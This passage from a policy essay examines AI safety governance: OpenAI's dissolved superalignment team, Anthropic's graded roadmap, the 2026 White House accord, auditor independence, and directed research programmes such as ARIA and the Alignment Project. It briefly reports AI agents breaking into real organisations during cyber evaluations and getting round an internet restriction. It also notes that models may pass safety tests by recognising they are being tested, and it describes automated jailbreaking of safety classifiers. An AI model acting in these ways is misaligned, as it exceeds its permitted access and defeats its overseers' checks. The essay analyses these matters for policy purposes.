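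The team lasted about ten months. On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. A few days later Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

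OpenAI's promise would have been hard to check, even in good faith. It covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured "to date", to be used over four years, and OpenAI didn't publish a schedule. If the company had 100 units of capacity in 2023 and doubled it every year, it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 unit-years to use over four years.

| How to read the promise | Unit-years for the team | Share of four years' computing |
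|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever the company has each year | 300 | 20% |
| 20 units, reserved for all four years | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20 unit-years in total, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% |

Many people outside the company remembered the promise as the version in the first row, but the wording fits the second or third better. Under the third version, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule. A yearly allocation that could be cut only with a named executive's approval would have been much easier to enforce.

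It is less clear that the shortage of computing power ended the team. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and his position was difficult after Altman returned. The accounts of refused requests come mostly from former OpenAI employees, and other research teams there were also competing for chips. Still, a famous leader and a public promise of resources gave the team little protection once it needed computing power that the product teams also wanted. The EU code addresses this problem by requiring companies to provide computing power as well as staff, though it doesn't set an amount.

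### Anthropic's roadmap as a plan

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the closest thing to a published plan with milestones at a leading AI company. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy introduced it in February 2026. The company describes the roadmap's goals as ambitious but achievable. It treats them as public targets rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress. Anthropic (2026) explains that many of the goals need departments with different managers to work together, and that a public deadline acts as a "forcing function" for this. GAO makes much the same argument about federal agencies.

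Anthropic has now graded several of the goals. The table combines the current roadmap with Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the original wording and dates.

| Goal | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
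| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Check systematically that training and behaviour match Claude's constitution, the document describing how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired, with some parts incomplete |
| Build an internal system that finds ways round safeguards better than outside bug hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
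| Investigate attacks automatically, with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Carry out most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The goal on finding ways round safeguards is the best measure on the list. Anthropic's bounty programmes pay outsiders who can get past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the outsiders' best results with those of its automated system in 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system did better in 23 and equally well in one, and it took one or two days where the bounty programmes had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had chosen this comparison in February, before it knew the result, so it could not pick a flattering test afterwards.

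This evidence is limited in two ways. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones. The result also measures how well Anthropic's testers perform rather than how well its safeguards do. A system that gets past the filters 24 times has found 24 problems, and a customer would want to know how many of them Anthropic fixed. The company says it will publish a fuller account.

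The team for the first moonshot project was to list what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs and timelines, by 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September because it wanted the same people to work on its broader security improvements. That may well have been the right choice, and the company announced it openly and gave its reasons. When it later declared the project broadly achieved, it also admitted that it had not focused on the physical security that the goal described. Outsiders can see all this only because Anthropic kept the old wording. Most of the government plans in earlier sections lack such a candid record.

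The retired goal is more worrying. Anthropic had planned to inspect a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, and to use deliberately misaligned models to attack its own arguments for alignment. It did less work with the misaligned models than it had intended. It ran the data check, found nothing that existing reviews were missing, and stopped doing it routinely. A later re-run also found nothing. Landau's defence of duplication applies here, and two clean checks are little evidence that the existing reviews never miss anything, though stopping could still be a sensible saving. Retiring the goal also left alignment, one of the roadmap's four areas, without any dated goal. Anthropic says it is reflecting on which goals would work best.

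As a plan with metrics, the roadmap is ahead of the AI Action Plan because it has dates and a public log. The public version doesn't name who is responsible for each goal, and several goals are outputs, such as a report or a prototype. The largest goal, a list of security improvements, requires a "strong majority" of the items, but the company has partly redacted the list, so the public will have to take its word for the result. The target date for these improvements is July 2027, but Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

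Anthropic also grades its own performance. It has sometimes been frank about failure. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The change was reasonable, but nobody outside the company had to agree to it. The policy now provides for a yearly third-party review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures reduced risk. A reviewer with a slightly wider job could also grade the roadmap at little extra cost.

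### What changed after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got round a restriction on internet access, OpenAI paused most other work with its most capable models. It said it would resume training when it was confident it had enough additional safeguards.

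These pauses had real costs, and they are good evidence that somebody at OpenAI can stop work that makes money. But OpenAI, whose agents had escaped, also judged when its own safeguards were good enough. Its September proposal to require safety cases would change this a little. A developer would have to explain in advance why a system is safe enough, instead of waiting for somebody to prove that it is dangerous. How much difference this makes depends on who reads the case and whether that person can reject it.

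Britain has long experience of safety cases, including a notorious failure. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that BAE Systems had written a poor safety case for the aircraft, that the Ministry of Defence team in charge had not managed the work properly, and that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had never clarified its role. All three had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and each could also assume that the others had looked more carefully.

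Something similar can happen between an AI developer and an outside tester. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations. The year's incidents also revealed confusion between developers and Irregular, an outside firm that tests models' hacking ability. Suppose Halden supplies a model and a testing firm builds a practice network for it to attack. Halden assumes that the firm has cut the network off from the internet, while the firm assumes that Halden's monitors will stop the model if it strays, and neither checks its assumption with the other. One page of a contract could specify who isolates the network, who watches the model while it runs, who can switch it off, and who contacts any victim.

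Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations for a time and reassigned engineers to security and alignment. Reassigning staff is the fastest way for a company to change its priorities, since it takes no hiring or new rules, but the company can move them back just as fast. It can also delay the work they leave. In a small example from the roadmap's log, the moonshot project slipped by four and a half months when its staff were needed elsewhere.

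Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause in certain conditions. A board member defended that change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The November pause supports the argument for discretion, since no rule forced the company to stop. Critics can fairly reply that if a pause depends on the chief executive's judgement, the chief executive can also end it, and that a less cautious successor would have the same freedom.

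### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 resembles the three lines of defence, with a board committee added. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. A company controls and monitors its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

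This is a sound structure, and it would have been surprising for American AI companies to agree on it two years earlier. But although the companies promise to meet regularly and develop common standards, the accord has no common auditor and no testing method. A company could meet the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor whether that auditor spends six months with full access to its systems or a week reading documents. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what the auditor found. And where a founder controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, the founder can replace the directors on an independent committee.

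Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal duty. However, its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year will miss a good deal at a company that changes its models every few weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with some. He also wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control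 over the general pace of AI development.

Nuclear power has used a similar arrangement for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American power plants, where they can walk into the control room and read the logs. They work for the commission, which limits how long they can stay at one plant so that they don't become too friendly with its staff. An embedded evaluator at Halden would be in a weaker position, because Halden could withdraw its invitation and no regulator would be waiting for the evaluator's report.

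Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. One of its new roadmap goals is to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who pays them, what they can see and how to protect their independence. Its rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports already provide some protection. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on work from AI companies. Reviewers may publish criticism as long as they don't disclose confidential information. But an outside review is compulsory only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

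Suitable evaluators may be hard to find, because few organisations have both the skill and the independence. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, is an obvious candidate. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it less dependent on any one company. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Still, Sagan's warning about extra guards applies here too, because giving an evaluator an employee's access gives thieves another organisation to target.

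### Making audits a legal duty

Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, which goes further than voluntary promises. A company can stop following a voluntary accord without announcing it, but it must obey a law unless it persuades the legislature or a court to change it. A law also protects careful companies from rivals that would save money by skipping the audit.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee an honest audit, however, and the best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, but each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied 473 plants and found that, under this system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

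For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone repeat a sample of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Judging an AI company's safeguards is also much harder than measuring smoke, so a friendly auditor's errors would probably be harder to catch.

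Both the accord and the Illinois law could adopt parts of this design. The six companies could pay into a common fund that assigns each of them an auditor, and a second team could repeat a few of the tests without warning. The accord currently allows Halden's managers to interview three auditors and hire the one that seems least likely to delay the launch.

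## Large directed research programmes for AI safety

An auditor can check whether a company's safeguards work as described, but nobody yet knows which safeguards would work on AI systems much more capable than people. Some people want a government to research this question through one large directed programme, in which a single leader chooses the lines of research, moves money between them and stops those that fail. Others would rather fund many independent groups.

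The economist Samuel Hammond called in 2023 for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, and other proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China also recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*), but its aim was to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. A programme to build AGI first could conflict with one to make AI safe.

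### What the Manhattan Project, Apollo and CERN had

General Leslie Groves had unusual power as leader of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. After taking charge in September 1942, he could award contracts, build whole towns and claim scarce materials ahead of most other war work. A small committee supervised him, and very few members of Congress knew what the project's money was for.

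He also had enough money to avoid choosing a method too early. In May 1942 the government's scientific advisers couldn't tell which of five ways to make fuel for a bomb would be fastest, so they recommended pursuing all five. The project dropped the centrifuge within months, but built factories for two rival methods of enriching uranium as well as reactors to make plutonium. It later added a third enrichment method, and in 1945 the three worked partly in sequence, each supplying the next. In the summer of 1944 scientists found that the simplest bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium from the reactors. The Los Alamos laboratory quickly reorganised around a harder design that a small group had been studying since 1943.

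Apollo had the clearest goal, with a specific result and a deadline. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked the country to land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the end of the decade. NASA compared several ways of getting there, mostly on paper, and chose one in 1962. The deadline also had a drawback, because it put NASA and its contractors under heavy pressure to keep to the schedule. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and investigators found many faults in the spacecraft's design and workmanship.

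CERN, sometimes proposed as a model for AI safety research, is partly decentralised. Its member states fund it roughly in proportion to their national income, and its director-general runs the accelerators, but universities and institutes elsewhere employ most of the scientists who work on the large experiments. Two of those experiments, ATLAS and CMS, searched for the Higgs boson with different detectors and separate analyses, and both announced in July 2012 that they had found a new particle. An AI version might give many teams access to one very expensive computing centre and let them choose what to study.

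The three also had far more money than AI safety research does. A 2009 Congressional Research Service comparison put the Manhattan Project at about $22 billion over five years and Apollo at about $98 billion over fourteen, both in 2008 dollars.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, is a better guide for a modern government, because the health department and the Pentagon shared the lead and private companies did most of the work. The two departments announced the programme in May 2020. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline, led on the science, and General Gustave Perna led on manufacturing and supply. They aimed to deliver 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021.

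GAO reported in February 2021 that the programme spread its risks by backing six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, so that one technology could fail without ending the effort. Companies overlapped development stages that normally run in sequence, and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. By the end of January 2021, five of the six vaccines had entered final-stage trials and two had emergency authorisation. GAO found that development had otherwise generally followed traditional practices.

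Production was slower, and by 31 January the companies with authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million doses, about 32% of the 200 million due by the end of March. GAO blamed limited manufacturing capacity, disrupted supplies and a shortage of trained workers. Officials had also hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then.

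Slaoui and Perna's shared leadership did not prevent a remarkable scientific result, probably because they had separate jobs, plenty of money and the president's support. It also helped that the Food and Drug Administration, rather than the two leaders, judged whether each vaccine was safe and effective, using trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

The programme's contribution to this speed is less certain. Pfizer, whose vaccine was authorised first, took no government money for development, although it had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion. The programme also relied on decades of earlier research by scattered groups. Katalin Karikó, whose work made the first two vaccines possible, had struggled for years to win grants, and a directed programme set up in 2000 might well have left her out.

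### What AI safety lacks

| Programme | Did its leaders control the money? | What would count as success? | Did it pay for several approaches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | A bomb that explodes | Yes, at great expense |
| Apollo | Yes | Astronauts home from the Moon by 1970 | Mostly on paper, before 1962 |
| CERN | For the accelerators | A discovery that two experiments confirm | Yes |
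| Operation Warp Speed | Yes, jointly | Authorised vaccines and enough doses | Yes, six vaccines |
| AI safety research in 2026 | Nobody leads the whole field | No agreed test | Yes, with little money for each |

A government could most easily fill the first of the three gaps in the last row. President Trump's November 2025 order on the Genesis Mission shows how, although the mission uses AI to speed up scientific research and is not a safety programme. The order put the Energy Department in charge and gave it 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate a new computing platform on one of them. An outsider could check both steps, though the order couldn't guarantee that Congress would pay for them.

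The lack of an agreed test is a much harder problem. *Alignment* means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and researchers have no test for it comparable to a bomb test or a vaccine trial. A model may pass every safety test because it recognises that it is being tested, and researchers cannot run a controlled trial in which only half the population is exposed to a superhuman system.

The physicists of 1942 could also infer from theory that a bomb was probably possible, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether alignment is easy, hard or impossible. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants any central project to keep assessing how difficult alignment is. If methods for reducing deception keep working as models grow, that would be one sign that alignment is relatively easy. If such methods keep failing, the project should be ready to stop.

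### Safeguarded AI changes course

Britain has a small directed programme that has already had to change its plan. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research and gives its programme directors wide freedom. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme studies *formal verification*, proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case in the mathematical model.

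ARIA's original plan for the programme, from early 2024, had three technical areas. The first would build a language for describing real-world systems and a tool for checking proofs. The second would train AI to write the descriptions and proofs, and the third would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid. Together they would produce a "gatekeeper", an AI system intended to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

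| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Cancelled the main phase of the AI training work | Ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the same abilities |
| Early 2026 | Cancelled a second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity | AI had advanced faster than expected, and the need in cybersecurity was more urgent |
| May 2026 | Replaced the goal of agreement on gatekeepers with making society more resilient | Timely international agreement looked less likely |

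The first decision was very quick. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple recalls telling two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed to stop in a single call. ARIA later moved the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to the proof tools. This is a good argument for discretion, since a committee bound to the 2024 plan might have spent the money on abilities that companies were about to provide anyway. But the decision came shortly before applications closed, so it wasted some of the work of teams that had prepared bids.

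Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run it from the start, is now its director. Ammann's new plan in *Safeguarded AI* gives an end date of late 2027 but no dated technical milestones. She promises to keep "recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier", which is sensible in a fast-moving field but makes it hard for outsiders to tell when the programme has fallen behind.

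For its cybersecurity work, ARIA invited two types of team to apply, one to build and verify critical software and the other to attack it. If the attackers fail, that will be much better evidence than a count of proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for systems such as power grids. Verified software from an earlier American programme withstood sustained attacks by experts, including on a manned helicopter, which gives some reason for optimism.

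So far ARIA's results are mostly intermediate. By May 2026 it had allocated all the money set aside for tools. One team studying drug supply chains had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models and begun working with companies.

The new plan also has a narrower connection to AI safety. The gatekeeper would have restrained powerful AI directly, whereas a verified firewall helps people withstand attacks by it. A proof shows only that software meets its specification, so people still have to notice if the specification leaves out something important. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". The programme uses AI agents to write its proofs, so it partly depends on other researchers keeping those models steerable.

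ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) shows how the agency tries to keep its directors' freedom in check. ARIA introduced a yearly evaluation of each programme, which it uses to judge where to invest. It spent £152 million of the £184 million it was allowed, and says it doesn't try to spend up to the limit. This removes a common reason to keep funding weak projects, though ARIA still judges its own programmes.

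### The Alignment Project makes many small bets

The Alignment Project, led by UK AISI, pools money from governments, companies and charities to fund many research teams. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* described it as a £15 million fund. It reached £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and ARIA. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits at the launch. An expert board advises the project.

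The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries, with grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant would be about £450,000. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute asks applicants to work on at least one of two questions: how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to, and how to build systems that don't try. Teams that design better monitoring and teams that study how models acquire goals can therefore both apply.

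The milestones in this structure apply only to individual projects. The UK AI Security Institute pays each team monthly in arrears once it has submitted a milestone report. Those reports may show whether 60 teams are doing the work they promised, but not whether alignment as a whole is any closer to being solved.

The fund had planned to decide on applications by 19 November 2025 but did not announce the first grants until 20 February 2026. The government said then that a second round would follow, and in March the project's website still gave that summer as the expected reopening date. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. Most of the research is less than a year old, so the grants are the main result so far.

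Money may not be the main obstacle to another round of the Alignment Project. According to The Straits Times, the government promised £100 million in October for a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats, nearly four times as much as the project's first round.

Sixty teams are also less independent than they look if they all need approval from the same fund. A second fund gives rejected applicants another chance. The AI Safety Fund, for example, was founded in late 2023 by leading AI developers and philanthropic partners with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund chose one group of projects from over 100 proposals. But AI companies help to pay for both funds, so research that might embarrass those companies needs some money from elsewhere.

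### A government AGI project with seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a much more extreme form of central direction, in which the US government takes over the development of AGI. The paper suggests seven features that would make such a project less dangerous, but doesn't argue for the project or predict that it will happen.

| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reports of danger | Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever the computing behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability |
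| Pauses | Any technical employee can stop a training run through one contact, but longer stops need more senior approval |
| A board | Civilian technical experts, with powers from Congress, must approve risky steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks whether the safeguards work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate body tracks rival countries and plans for events such as theft of the model |
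| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty that limits AI |
| Automated research | The board limits how far AI systems may speed up their own development |

The rule on pauses is modelled on Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. The rule lets the person who first sees a danger act on it, but a spy or a mistaken employee could also stop the project for an hour.

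Separating the intelligence body from the builders is another good precaution, because builders have a reason to exaggerate how close a rival is. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was far from having one, yet the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience.

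The paper draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance but doesn't report how many people took part or how much they agreed. The interviews are therefore a source of ideas rather than evidence that experts support these seven features. Hastings-Woodhouse also acknowledges that some of the features need science that doesn't exist. For example, the technical teams would have to give the board a convincing safety case before each major step, and nobody can yet write one for a model far more advanced than today's. The project should expect to pause as a result, possibly for a long time.

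A single project could pause more easily than today's companies can, because it would have no domestic rival to overtake it. One set of secrets would also be easier to guard than several.

The greatest objection is that whoever controlled the project might gain enormous power. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves this problem largely outside the paper's scope, though two of the features address it a little. The board would rule only on technical safety, and the crisis planners would prepare for an attempted coup by people inside the project. But the planners might work in the Defense Department and the president would probably nominate the board, so neither safeguard would help much if the president abused the project.

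Centralisation would also weaken outside checks. The paper notes that the project might absorb many or even most of the companies' staff, leaving few people with the right skills to question it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively argued against a single Western AGI project in 2024, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power.

Most of this objection doesn't apply to a central programme that only does safety research. Such a programme could still waste money or back the wrong theory, but its leader wouldn't control the most powerful AI in the world.

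### When nobody knows which approach will work

In reply to all these plans, people who prefer many groups argue that a director can't concentrate money on the right approach without knowing what it is. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Even Hastings-Woodhouse would give each safety research agenda in a government project its own team, because it isn't clear which of them, if any, will succeed.

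The strength of this reply depends on how much a director can learn from a cheap early experiment. Suppose there are ten equally promising approaches, only one of them works, and a proper trial of each costs £30 million. A director with £60 million who picks two at random has a 20% chance of including the right one. The director could instead pilot all ten for £3 million each and spend the remaining £30 million on a full trial of whichever did best. If the pilots identify the right approach 60% of the time, the chance of success rises to 60%. Starting with many groups is better here whenever the pilots identify the right approach more than 20% of the time.

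Pilot projects may mislead in alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* warns that methods which work on today's models may not work on more capable ones. If so, a director who narrows the field early may keep the approaches that suit weak models and cancel the one that would have worked on stronger models. A government would then do better to keep several approaches going for longer, as Groves did with his fuel factories, and accept that most of the money will go to approaches that fail.

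The programme also needs somebody to fund larger trials of the best ideas once the 60 pilot teams finish their grants. Otherwise, the fund will have paid for only the cheaper part of the plan. Some ideas can't be tested cheaply because they need the newest models and more computing power than a university has. A shared facility like CERN would help with the computing, but companies would still have to provide the models.

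Britain now has a director who can move £18 million after a conversation and a fund that spreads £27 million across 60 teams. They work on different problems, so comparing their results won't show which structure is better. It would still be useful if those running them published, before the results arrive, what evidence would lead them to expand or drop an approach.
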